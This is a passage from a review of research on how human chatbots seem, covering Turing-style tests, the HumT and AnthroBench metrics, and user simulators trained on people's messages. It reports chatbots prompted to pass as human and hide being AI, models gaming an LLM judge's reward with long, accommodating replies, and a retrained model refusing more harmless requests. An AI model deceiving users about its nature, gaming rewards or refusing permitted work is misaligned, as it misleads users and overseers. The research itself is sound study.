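*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) is a much larger study, with 72,191 tests. In these, 1,916 human judges and ten machine judges assessed answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems. Conversation was only one of six tasks, alongside captioning images, associating words, naming colours, naming objects and predicting where people look, so the total isn't comparable with Jones and Bergen's 1,023 five-minute games.

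They conclude that AI systems are coming close to passing as human in both language and vision. They also find that a system's ability to imitate people hardly correlated with its scores on conventional measures of AI performance. This is another reason to doubt that chatbots become human-like just by getting better at other things.

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. Judges looked at one finished answer or conversation at a time and said whether a human or a machine had produced it. The researchers averaged the percentage of human answers that judges called human and the percentage of machine answers that they called machine. An average of 50% means that judges could not tell the two apart, and 100% means that they always could. In conversations with the chatbots of the time, judges correctly identified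 66% of the people and 47% of the machines, an average of about 57%.

By that measure, the older chatbots were already nearly indistinguishable from people. Judges took Facebook's Blender for a human 67% of the time when it was talking to another machine, slightly more often than they took people talking to each other for humans. This surprised the researchers, so they also ran a live test, in which judges put up to 20 questions to a person and to GPT-3.5 Turbo and then correctly said which was which every time.

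Judges in the live test, unlike those in the other, could choose the topics and compare the model with a real person, and they often asked about personal matters such as family. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) isolates the effect of questioning better, because its judges read transcripts of other judges' live conversations. The readers were less accurate than the judges who had asked the questions, and did worse than chance overall. GPT-4.5's win is more impressive than Blender's because it came in live games against a person, where judges had caught every earlier model.

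The win is also limited to text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken dialogue, and human judges classified about 73% of the recordings correctly.

### When machines do the judging

Even simple machine judges did better than the human judges in Zhang and colleagues' study, which fits the success of Pagan and colleagues' classifier. By contrast, *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026), a news report from the same month, described tests in which seven chatbots acting as judges spotted only three AI participants in 98 tests.

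The research behind that report is *When machines judge humanness*, published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*. Seven models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked a hidden partner up to ten questions and then estimated the probability that it was human. The study gives a total of 238 tests, not 98. Both figures could be right if each of the seven models questioned all 20 human participants, which would account for 140 tests and leave 98 with a machine.

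Müller (2026), in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*, adds that the human participants were members of the research group, and that the machines were given one of two prompts. Half of the 98 machines had only a brief instruction to seem human and hide what they were, and the judges caught three of these 49 (6.1%). They caught none of those with a detailed prompt, which asked for a consistent personality, short and varied answers and the occasional small mistake.

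Part of the explanation is that these judges called almost everyone human. That doesn't fully explain it, because they gave the machines an average 88% probability of being human and the people only 78%. They most often cited authentic personality and believable emotion, much like the people who took GPT-4.5 for a person. The judges were models from around the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better. Nine models that listened to the recordings in *Human or Machine?* averaged 45% accuracy, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%, ten points below the human judges. Whether LLMs can tell people from models matters to developers who use them as judges in training. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tests LLM judges on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's transcripts, and *HAL* uses the transcripts to build a score for human-likeness.

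The machine judges that succeeded were trained differently from those that failed. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs for the task, using answers whose source they knew, whereas the seven chatbots had to rely on a general idea of what people are like. Jones and Bergen's human judges had no such training either, and played four games without learning which of their verdicts were right. Jones and Bergen propose giving judges practice with feedback to test whether people can learn to tell a person from a model.

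## HumT and AnthroBench: scoring the text itself

A Turing test takes many games to produce a single win rate. Another approach is to score the wording of a message, regardless of who wrote it, which a program can do for hundreds of thousands of replies. HumT gives each text a single number for how much it sounds like a particular person speaking. AnthroBench counts anthropomorphic behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings. Both teams worry about chatbots that seem too human, so they treat a high score as a possible warning sign.

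### How HumT works

Cheng and colleagues start from the fact that some sentences sound odd after the words "it said". In ordinary writing, the "it" that says something is usually a report, a sign or a company, so "I love you!" fits better after "she said". A language model can put a number on the fit, because it assigns a probability to any string of words. The researchers used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. For a text *s*, the score is

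HumT(*s*) = log [ (P("He said *s*") + P("She said *s*")) / P("It said *s*") ]

where P is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the whole string. The researchers use only the first 300 characters of a text, which is about the length of the assistant's fifty-word answer about the driving test, and average each probability over 100 runs.

Suppose GPT-2 gave "I love you!" a probability of 6 in a million after "he said", 8 in a million after "she said" and 2 in a million after "it said". The score would be log(14/2), or about 1.95, so the text would be seven times as probable with a human speaker. If "2 + 2 = 4" had probabilities of 1, 1 and 4 in a million, its score would be log(2/4), or about −0.69.

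As printed, the formula divides the sum of two probabilities by a third, so a text that fitted all three openings equally well would score log 2, about 0.69, instead of zero. This doesn't affect comparisons between texts, which Cheng and colleagues mostly use the score for.

Among real chatbot outputs, "You can call me Claude" scores above zero and program code scores below zero. High-scoring outputs contain more pronouns, especially "I", and more warm language, while low-scoring outputs contain more numbers and longer words and sentences.

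To validate HumT, four students judged whether each of 120 texts seemed to come from a "humanlike entity". Half the texts were LLM outputs and half came from the web. The students agreed substantially, with a Fleiss' kappa above 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The texts that most of them called human-like had higher HumT scores on average.

This is decent evidence that HumT measures tone as Cheng and colleagues define it, but not that a high-scoring reply would pass for a person's. The students worked on closely related research, knew the project and had detailed instructions about what to look for. In an example from their answer form, "humanlike entity" is ticked for "Hello! How can I assist you today?", which few people outside customer service would write.

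LLM outputs scored higher than ordinary web pages but lower than people's responses to the same prompts. The comparison with people is more informative because the prompts matched. Chatbot replies differ from web pages in many ways besides authorship, since a reply addresses someone and most web pages do not.

### Human-like, or just friendly?

Changing the opening words lets the same formula measure other impressions a text gives of its speaker. Cheng and colleagues call this family of scores SocioT. They calculated four of them for LLM outputs and correlated each with HumT. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rise together perfectly, and −1 that one falls perfectly as the other rises.

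| Score | Higher if the text fits better after... | ...than after | Correlation with HumT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social closeness | "My friend said", "My wife said" and similar | "The stranger said" | 0.87 |
| Status | "He commanded", "He proclaimed", "He demanded" | "He pleaded", "He mentioned", "He asked" | −0.80 |
| Femininity | "She said" | "He said" | 0.47 |
| Warmth | "The friend said", "The mentor said" and similar | "The enemy said", "The dictator said" and similar | 0.45 |

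Human-like outputs therefore tended to sound close, warm, feminine and low in status. Cheng and colleagues consider this harmful because closeness and warmth from a system without feelings may lead people to rely on it too much, and a feminine, subservient tone may reinforce the stereotype of the female assistant. They take the link between tone and harm from earlier research and did not measure harm to users.

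The correlations also raise doubts about what HumT measures. A correlation of 0.87 means that about three quarters of the variation in HumT goes along with variation in closeness, even though "my friend" and "the stranger" are both human. A score that barely separates humanness from closeness will underrate how human curt people sound. Ayad and Mitra (2026), who use HumT in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, acknowledge that doing so presumes a human style is friendly, intimate and warm. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, some judges took ELIZA for a person because it was rude.

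The status score can be low simply because a text contains a question. "He asked" naturally comes before a question, so "What is cryptography?" gets a low-status score. Question marks are among the features that lower the score most, so some of chatbots' apparent subservience may just come from asking questions.

Ayad and Mitra gave four models 690 simulated requests to judge who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest average HumT score but used words like "I" or "we" in only 12% of its replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score but used them in 84%. GPT-4.1 Mini was more human-like in its friendlier tone and Gemini 2.5 Flash in how often it referred to itself, so a single score cannot capture both.

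### Do people prefer a less human tone?

Cheng and colleagues compared HumT scores in more than 400,000 examples from five datasets that record which of several replies to a prompt was preferred. In all five, the preferred replies had lower scores on average, although developers often assume that people like chatbots to sound human. The difference was largest in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with about 1,500 people in 75 countries. Its preferred replies averaged about 0.04 and its rejected ones about 0.08, which makes the preferred replies about 4% less human-like. (The paper's text swaps these two figures once, but its conclusion and percentages make the intended order clear.) Greetings were a possible exception because the preferred ones scored slightly higher, but that difference could be chance.

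The four per cent gap is small, and tone may not have caused it. The pairs usually came from different models, so one reply was often better in other ways too. To "how old are you?", one model answered "i am 30 years old" and another said that it was an AI without a physical form. Someone may have preferred the second answer because it was true. Length could also matter, because wordier outputs tend to have lower HumT scores and people often favour longer answers. And one of the five datasets, UltraFeedback, records an AI's preferences, so it is weak evidence of what users like.

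A fairer test would compare two versions of one model, and Cheng and colleagues trained two suitable versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. They trained the first, which they call DumT, with DPO on 500 pairs of replies selected so that the preferred reply also had the lower HumT score. As a control, they trained another copy on 500 preference pairs chosen without regard to HumT. *HAL* later did the opposite of DumT, training models to seem more human.

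DumT's replies had lower HumT scores than the original model's or the control's. For each of 500 prompts, chosen because DumT's reply scored clearly lower than the original's, three people compared the two replies. Most judges preferred DumT's reply for 40% of the prompts and the original's for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people who preferred DumT found it "less wordy" or disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry", and one complained of the original's "bestie vibes". Others liked the original for being friendly. The controlled comparison therefore suggests that people can do without the human tone, but it doesn't show that they prefer replies without it.

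Cheng and colleagues also conclude that DumT performs as well as the original, based on RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two replies higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test | Original | Control | DumT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65% | 68% | 70% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 54% | 91% | 81% |
| General chat, easier pairs | 91% | 22% | 12% |
| General chat, harder pairs | 91% | 28% | 16% |
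| Harmless requests that a model should answer | 74% | 74% | 49% |

Despite the overall improvement, DumT's accuracy fell sharply on two of the chat tests, where it picked the worse reply more than four times out of five. The control's accuracy also fell sharply, so most of the damage probably came from the DPO training itself rather than from selecting pairs by HumT. The drop on harmless requests, however, occurred only in DumT.

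Cheng and colleagues point out that style explains some of these swings. In the mathematics test, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model that has learned to avoid "I" can score well without reasoning any better. In the chat tests, the better replies tend to sound more human, so DumT is penalised for sounding less human, as intended. The results are therefore poor evidence of whether DumT became more or less capable. Prompting a model to be less human-like worked worse than training, because people disliked the replies, which often seemed "robotic".

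### How AnthroBench counts behaviours

AnthroBench, by Ibrahim and colleagues, measures how often a model exhibits each of 14 anthropomorphic behaviours, which fall into four categories. It reports the results as a profile of the model rather than a single human-likeness score.

| Category | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claiming to be a person | sentience; a personal history; personal relationships; words such as "I" and "we" |
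| Claiming inner states | desires; emotions; agency, meaning the capacity to set goals and act on them |
| Claiming a body | a physical form; movement; senses such as taste and smell |
| Building a relationship with the user | empathy; validation, meaning treating the user's feelings or opinions as legitimate; relatability, meaning sharing similar feelings or experiences; calling the user a friend or partner |

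The list leaves out style, so AnthroBench would probably rate the assistant's "I'm sorry to hear that!" answer about the driving test as more anthropomorphic than "nooo. was it the roundabout".

To prompt these behaviours, the researchers wrote 120 questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote each one for eight scenarios, including planning a trip, making friends with the chatbot and coping with burnout, which produced 960 opening messages. In one version of the childhood question, the user has just run a first 5k and remembers barely managing a lap of the playground. Gemini 1.5 Pro also played the user, continuing each conversation until the chatbot had replied five times, which gave 4,800 replies per chatbot.

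Three LLM judges, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, then checked every reply for 13 of the behaviours. A word count was enough for the first-person pronouns. Each judge answered yes or no three times, and its most common answer became its vote. A behaviour counted as present if at least two judges voted yes.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large and found similar profiles across the four. Relationship-building was the most common category, followed by first-person pronouns. Only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of every model's replies. Conversations about friendship and life coaching had the most anthropomorphic behaviour. The order of the categories stayed the same when other models played the user, and when the simulated user was needy or argumentative.

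### Do the behaviours build up during a conversation?

For nine of the 14 behaviours, in at least half of the conversations that contained the behaviour, it first appeared after the chatbot's first reply. Ibrahim and colleagues rightly conclude that tests with a single reply miss a lot, but the finding doesn't show that chatbots become more anthropomorphic as they talk.

There are four later replies and only one first reply, so late first appearances are what one would expect even if nothing changed. If a behaviour has the same chance *p* of appearing in every reply, then among five-reply conversations that contain it, the share in which it appears in the first reply is

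*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)⁵).

With a 10% chance per reply, 24% of first appearances come in the first reply and 76% come later. Later replies account for the majority whenever the chance per reply is below about 48%.

The researchers also found that anthropomorphic behaviour was more likely in a reply if the previous reply had contained it, especially claims about inner states or a body. They suggest that such behaviour may set a pattern for the conversation. The simulated user may have caused the pattern instead, because it was instructed to keep the conversation focused on its opening question. If that question was about the chatbot's childhood, for example, each follow-up gave the chatbot another chance to claim it had one.

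*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested for a build-up more directly. Simulated users talked to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for up to 12 turns. Some users increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, grew attached to it or came to depend on it, while control users did none of these things. According to the main LLM judge, all eight models accepted human qualities more readily when the user kept pressing them. This is better evidence that a conversation can draw out the behaviour, though it doesn't show that models drift this way in an ordinary chat without such pressure.

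### How far to trust the judges

The AnthroBench judges matched the level of agreement between human raters, but that is a low standard for some behaviours. Ibrahim and colleagues had three people rate each of 924 replies. The table gives results for five behaviours. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Precision is roughly how often the human majority agreed with the LLM judges' majority label.

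| Behaviour | Human raters agreed | Krippendorff's alpha | Precision of LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal history | 87% | 0.62 | 91% |
| Physical movement | 84% | 0.55 | 92% |
| Validation | 70% | 0.27 | 81% |
| Relatability | 61% | 0.20 | 76% |
| Empathy | 56% | 0.11 | 64% |

People usually agree on whether a chatbot has claimed to have had a childhood, but they agree much less on whether it has shown empathy. Relationship-building, the most common category, includes empathy and so has the least reliable counts. A claim that one model is slightly more empathetic than another therefore deserves more suspicion than a claim that it invents a past more often.

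Agreement among LLM judges doesn't solve this problem. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), which examines how users informally compare models, LLM judges agreed with one another on anthropomorphism 70% of the time on average. People agreed with one another 40% of the time and with the LLM judges only 22% of the time. The figures for people are rough because they varied greatly, but the judges clearly had something in common that the people did not share.

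Two judges' scores can correlate highly and still lead to different conclusions. Singh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 score the same 800 conversations, and the overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80, which researchers commonly accept as good. Yet the judges' scores led to opposite conclusions on 10 of the 24 comparisons between pressing users and the control. The correlation was high largely because both judges separated the most accommodating models from the most resistant ones. Within a single model's conversations, it averaged only 0.47. Both judges ranked the models in the same order, so rankings of models are safer than estimates of how much a given conversation changed a model.

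### Testing AnthroBench on 1,101 people

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether the behaviours affect how human a chatbot seems to its user. They instructed one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to present itself as sentient, with a body, a past and emotions, and to agree to go for a run if a user suggested it. They instructed the other to avoid the word "I", deny having any such traits and offer no empathy or validation. The 1,101 participants each talked to one version for 10 to 20 minutes, knowing that it was an AI.

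Afterwards they filled in the anthropomorphism part of the Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck and colleagues designed in 2009 for rating robots. Each item is a pair of opposites, such as "machine-like" and "human-like", with a five-point scale between them. Ibrahim and colleagues left out one pair that assumes the system has a body.

| Scale, from 1 to 5 | Version with many behaviours | Version with few |
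|---|---|---|
| Fake to natural | 4.20 | 3.71 |
| Artificial to lifelike | 3.97 | 3.06 |
| Machine-like to human-like | 3.99 | 3.01 |
| Unconscious to conscious | 3.83 | 3.23 |
| Average | 4.00 | 3.25 |

The average difference was three quarters of a point. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as 14.9% higher, which is the difference divided by five points; relative to the lower score, the increase is 23%. The rank-biserial correlation, which measures how much the two groups' scores overlap, was 0.41. This means a random participant who had talked to the more anthropomorphic version would give a higher rating than a random participant from the other group about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

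Participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph. The researchers scored these descriptions with AnthroScore, a program that estimates whether a text treats its subject as a "he" or "she" or as an "it". For the typical participant, a human framing was four times as likely as a non-human one after using the more anthropomorphic version, and three times as likely after using the other. The statistical evidence for this difference was weaker than for the questionnaire, but the difference matters because nobody had asked the participants whether the chatbot seemed human.

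The experiment shows that the behaviours together make a chatbot seem more human, but not which of them do so, because the instructions changed all of them at once. The two versions also differed far more than the four commercial models did, so the result is weak evidence that users would notice a modest difference between two real products.

Even the lower-rated chatbot, which avoided "I" and denied having feelings, scored 3.25, slightly above the midpoint. Something other than the 14 behaviours, perhaps its fluency or its apparent grasp of what users meant, must have made it seem fairly human.

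### Newer models against people

*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) used the AnthroBench behaviours to score eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scores are not comparable with those of the 2024 models because the study used three different LLM judges and its simulated users revealed personal matters in a planned order, for example starting with small talk and ending with their fears. The study also added a human baseline, which the original lacked, by applying the same judges to people in an existing collection of emotional-support chats.

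All eight models showed more empathy and validation than the human supporters, whatever order the disclosures came in. On a scale where 1 means every reply showed the behaviour, the gap ranged from 0.14 to 0.59 for empathy and from 0.14 to 0.56 for validation. The models made fewer claims than the supporters about having a personal history or being sentient.

In one of the human chats, someone was anxious about a test. The supporter first said this was a valid reason for anxiety, then, when the talk turned to the result, asked, "What was your score?" That question is much like "was it the roundabout". But GPT-4.1 kept offering comfort after the simulated user had gone back to practical matters. It answered a remark about a budget with "It's tough when you're working hard" and more encouragement. The two conversations had different topics, so they only illustrate the pattern.

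Judging by the human baseline, the total count in an AnthroBench profile does not measure how closely a chatbot resembles people. A chatbot would behave more like the human supporters if it showed less empathy and validation, which would lower its count, but also, in one respect, if it invented a childhood, which would raise it. The comparison is limited because people and models were answering different messages, and supporters in a research dataset may not talk as friends do. Even so, gaps this large make it hard to treat greater empathy as a sign of human-likeness.

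### Can text alone show how human a chatbot seems?

HumT and AnthroBench both rely on the assumption that something in a chatbot's words determines the impression it makes. *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions*, a pilot study from Duisburg-Essen, found that users' impressions did not match an automatic score well, which casts some doubt on that assumption. The study compared only three chatbots, too few to show that a measure is bad, since a single unusual chatbot could change the ranking. But nobody had pushed these chatbots to opposite extremes, so the study is closer to what a developer faces when comparing products than the experiment with two versions of Gemini is.

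Part of the mismatch may come from scoring messages when users are judging an exchange. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) reports how 1,100 users answered when asked whether anything had made them feel that they were, or were not, talking to a human. They mentioned qualities of the interaction, such as how the conversation flowed and whether the chatbot could see their point of view, more than abstract qualities such as consciousness or having a soul. HumT cannot measure flow because it scores each text in isolation. AnthroBench gives its judges each reply with the message before it, but none of their 14 questions is about flow. The finding is also evidence against the Godspeed questionnaire, since one of its four remaining scales is about consciousness.

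van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2025), in *Measure only what is measurable*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that researchers who predict users' opinions from transcripts rarely ask whether the transcripts contain enough information to do so. Their subject is customer-service chatbots, where the problem is easy to see. If a user has only pressed buttons marked "yes" and "no", the record may show whether the user got a refund but will reveal almost nothing about how the chatbot came across. They propose that every measure should come with "conversation requirements", like the system requirements for software, covering such things as the length of the exchange and whether users can write freely. Where a conversation falls short, researchers should use a questionnaire instead.

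Open-ended chats with an LLM are much richer than that, so the objection has less force against HumT and AnthroBench, but it still applies to one part of what they are meant to measure. A program that scores only text must give the same text the same score for every reader, even though readers differ. For example, Llama with its persona passed for the human more often with the older Prolific participants than with students. A text score can therefore at best predict the average impression in some group of readers, and researchers have to check it again for each new group.

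van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest a way to get more evidence from transcripts, which is to design chatbots that give users a reason to react. A chatbot that says "have a good day!" may get "you too!" in return, and a reply like that is a small sign of how the user sees it. Neither HumT nor AnthroBench scores what the user writes back.

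## User language models: supervised training on what people type

Chat logs contain many messages that people typed themselves, and the most direct way to make a model write like a person is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on those messages. Developers then don't need to define or score human-likeness, because the examples serve as the target. *HAL* attributes most of the gains in human-likeness so far to model size or broad supervised training.

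Researchers who train models on people's messages usually want a user simulator, which plays the human side of a conversation so that developers can test an assistant without recruiting people.

### Reversing the roles

Developers normally train a chatbot to produce the assistant's turns. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce the user's turns instead, and called the result a user language model. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and people in 192 countries. They first removed near-duplicates, including one prompt template that appeared in 81,196 conversations, which left about 344,000 conversations. GPT-4o then wrote a short summary, called the intent, of what each user wanted.

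Suppose a user asks for a cover letter, asks for a shorter version and then leaves. This conversation yields three training examples. In the first, the model gets only the intent, perhaps "get help with a job application", and must produce the opening message. In the second, it also gets that message and ChatGPT's answer, and must produce the request for a shorter version. In the third, it gets the intent and the whole conversation, and must produce a special marker that means the user has left.

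The intents are deliberately vague. In early trials, a model given every detail of the request just repeated it, and a model given no intent could not be steered towards a task.

The larger of the two resulting models, UserLM-8b, started from the base version of Llama 3 8B. Its perplexity on people's messages in PRISM, which it had not trained on, was 7.4, compared with 36.3 for Meta's assistant version of Llama 3 8B. Training a user model from the assistant version gave worse results, which fits Pagan and colleagues' finding that base models write the replies that are hardest to detect.

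### What the trained model does better

Naous and colleagues compared UserLM-8b with assistants prompted to play a user. They instructed the assistants to spread information over several turns, keep messages short and make occasional typos.

| Test | GPT-4o, prompted | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of human authorship, according to a detector | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
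| Words copied from the intent | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1 score) | 1 | 64 | – |
| Staying in the user's role | 39% | 94% | – |
| Sticking to the original request | 71% | 95% | – |

The detector was Pangram, a commercial program for spotting AI-written text. The F1 score combines the share of real conversation endings a model predicted with the share of its predicted endings that were right, and a perfect score is 100. GPT-4o almost never ended a conversation.

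The test of staying in role shows that models keep acting like assistants even when they are told to play the user. In the test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. Someone who needed to ask would presumably not know either, but GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer about 61% of the time.

In another experiment, simulated users asked a GPT-4o assistant for help with 65 maths and programming tasks. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score the more realistic estimate of how the assistant would do with real people.

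However, the simulator may have caused part of the drop. UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the information in each task, against 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements of its own, such as a ban on Python's built-in functions. The researchers also had to restrict its output in this experiment, which accounts for some of its brief, piecemeal style. They stopped it from opening messages with "I", "You" or "Here", prevented it from ending the conversation, and discarded verbatim repetitions and any message longer than 25 words.

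### Do stronger assistants imitate people worse?

Larger assistants weren't reliably better than smaller ones when prompted to simulate users. This is a weaker finding than the claim by Naous and colleagues that "better assistants yield worse simulators". They write that GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two of the six tests, and that Llama 3 8B beat its 1B relative on only one. Their table, however, shows the larger model winning three tests in each pair, although two of the Llama wins were by tiny margins. Size did help the models trained on users' messages, as UserLM-8b beat its 1B version on all six tests.

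*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulators with people more broadly. In the study, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and 31 simulators did the same tasks. An index from 0 to 100 measures similarity to people, including style, how quickly customers reveal information, and how they rate the service. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

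Newer OpenAI models tended to score higher, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet (66.0) outscored Claude Opus 4 (59.2), and Gemini 2.0 Flash (74.7) outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro (61.7). Models with greater general ability are evidently neither consistently better nor consistently worse at imitating users.

UserLM-8b scored 62.0, lower than 22 of the other 30 simulators. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, and it used expressions of certainty in 10.6% of its turns, compared with 1% for people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results of specialised simulators to difficulty following complex role-play instructions. That is plausible for UserLM-8b, because it was trained on vague intents and on people's conversations with ChatGPT rather than with an airline.

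*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) helps to reconcile these results by measuring naturalness and task performance separately. It also introduces a successor, UserLM-2.0, trained first with SFT on WildChat and then with reinforcement learning that rewards completing the task and sounding real. In the table, a conversation passes as human if at least one of three detectors rates it as more likely human than not. To count as usable, it must also convey at least 80% of the task's requirements, end properly and avoid basic errors such as switching roles.

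| Simulator | Requirements conveyed | Passed as human | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| UserLM-8b | 64% | 50% | 13% |
| UserLM-2.0 after SFT only | 76% | 68% | 28% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88% | 72% | 46% |
| People | 96% | 100% | 80% |

Prompted assistants follow instructions but are easy to detect, while models trained only by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sound more natural but stray from the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer and stronger assistant, was the most natural of the prompted assistants but did not close the gap.

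Naturalness scores depend heavily on the detector. Pangram's average score for UserLM-8b was 80% in the 2025 study but 40% in the study by Gul and colleagues. They used a newer version of Pangram and text from whole conversations, while the earlier test used only opening messages. The score for real people fell much less, from 90% to 85%.

### Real replies or a judge's score

A developer can train a model to imitate recorded replies, or let it write its own reply and have an LLM judge score how well that matches the real one. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compared the two methods using a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, and DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations that people wrote.

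When training on the judge's score, the model wrote 16 replies to each message. The judge rated each for similarity in meaning to the real reply and for including all the real reply's information, and GRPO reinforced the better ones. The alternative was to maximise the likelihood of the real reply (the probability the model gives to the words the person actually used), which SFT does directly.

Gandhi and colleagues also tried each method with a model that reasons in writing before it replies. This complicates the likelihood method, because nobody recorded what the real speaker was thinking. They therefore had the model write its own thoughts *z* about a conversation *x*, and trained it to raise the average of log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), where *y* is the real reply. This average is a lower bound on log *p*(*y* | *x*), the quantity they wanted to raise. Training makes the real reply more likely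 after each thought and reinforces the thoughts that helped most in predicting it.

Two annotators then compared the models' replies with the real ones in 100 conversations. The perplexities in the table are converted from the reported log-probabilities, assuming natural logarithms averaged over tokens.

| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Perplexity | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
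| None | −3.56 | 35 | 36.5% |
| SFT | −1.72 | 5.6 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, with reasoning | −1.24 | 3.5 | 49.75% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 81 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | about 27,000 | 0% |

Likelihood clearly worked better than the judge's scores. The scores rose throughout training, to about 1.8 out of 2 with reasoning and 1.4 without, but the real replies became less and less probable and the annotators never preferred the model. The models had learned to write long, overly accommodating replies, repeat recent turns word for word, and put several alternative replies in brackets. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the models learned other ways to raise their scores.

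The comparison between the two likelihood methods is much less certain, because with two annotators and 100 conversations, the gap of 2.5 points amounts to five judgments out of 200. The annotators chose the more natural and appropriate reply, not the one they thought a person had written, so a win rate near 50% does not show that they couldn't tell which reply was the person's.

The experiment also doesn't show that every judge would fail. The judge was the same 3-billion-parameter model the researchers were training, and many of the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use. The reward also did not measure style. Gandhi and colleagues had considered scoring it, but even Claude's style ratings correlated only weakly (0.35) with people's.

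Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a better result for a similarity reward in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*. When they trained with this reward after SFT, people picked the model over the real user about half the time in both chat and Reddit discussions, compared with 49% in chat and 41% on Reddit after SFT alone. A log-probability reward did worse according to an LLM judge, but their version left out the part of Gandhi and colleagues' method that directly makes the real reply more likely.

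### Training on synthetic "human-like" replies

Çalık and Akkus (2025), in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, used no human replies, citing a lack of good human-written datasets. One Llama 3 model wrote questions and another answered each twice, once with instructions to chat like a friend ("You are a human, so you should answer like a human being") and once with instructions to be formal and professional. This produced 10,884 pairs of answers. The researchers then used DPO, not SFT, to train three smaller models to favour the friendly answers.

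In an online vote, participants compared answers from a retrained model and its original and picked the more human-like one. They chose the retrained Llama and Qwen about 90% of the time and the retrained Mistral Nemo 80% of the time. Scores on most benchmarks barely changed, but on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, Llama and Mistral each dropped about nine points and Qwen dropped three.

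These votes show that the models came to sound less like assistants, but the comparison included no human answers. A voter could prefer "Quantum entanglement, man" to a textbook definition without thinking a person wrote either. Most voters were high school students, generally not native English speakers, and the questions came from the same process as the training data.

From synthetic data of this kind, a small model can learn whatever a larger one does when prompted to be casual. That could be valuable, given how much a persona prompt helped GPT-4.5 in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests. But the small model also learns the larger one's mistakes about how people write. The prompt's example of a conversational tone is "Sure thing! Let me help you find out more about that", which is how an assistant talks. Asked about the meaning of life, the retrained Llama opened chattily, then gave a bulleted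 list with the headings Connection, Purpose, Growth, Joy and Legacy.

Zhou and colleagues found similar errors when they asked GPT-5-mini to behave more like a real customer. The model became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty in 13% of its turns, about twice the human rate. It also used dashes in 73% of its turns, up from 59%, while people used them in under 2%.

The synthetic pairs also favour made-up personal experiences. In one pair, the preferred answer passes on advice from "my grandma", while the rejected answer explains that a language model has no personal experiences. Training on such pairs encourages anthropomorphic behaviour along with a casual style.

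### Where imitation falls short

Real transcripts avoid the problem of learning from a model's mistakes, but SFT has limits of its own. For a recorded reply of *n* tokens, it minimises

loss = −[log *p*(token 1) + log *p*(token 2) + … + log *p*(token *n*)],

where each probability depends on the conversation and on the earlier tokens of the real reply.

Each recorded reply is only one of many that the person could have sent. A friend who answered "failed my driving test again" with "nooo. was it the roundabout" might equally have written "gutted for you" or "want me to come over". The loss rewards only the recorded reply, even if another would have been better. Wang and colleagues make this objection to all training that tries to match one reply. A large dataset reduces the problem because similar conversations will contain some of the other replies, but a developer who wants to imitate one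 particular person has far fewer examples.

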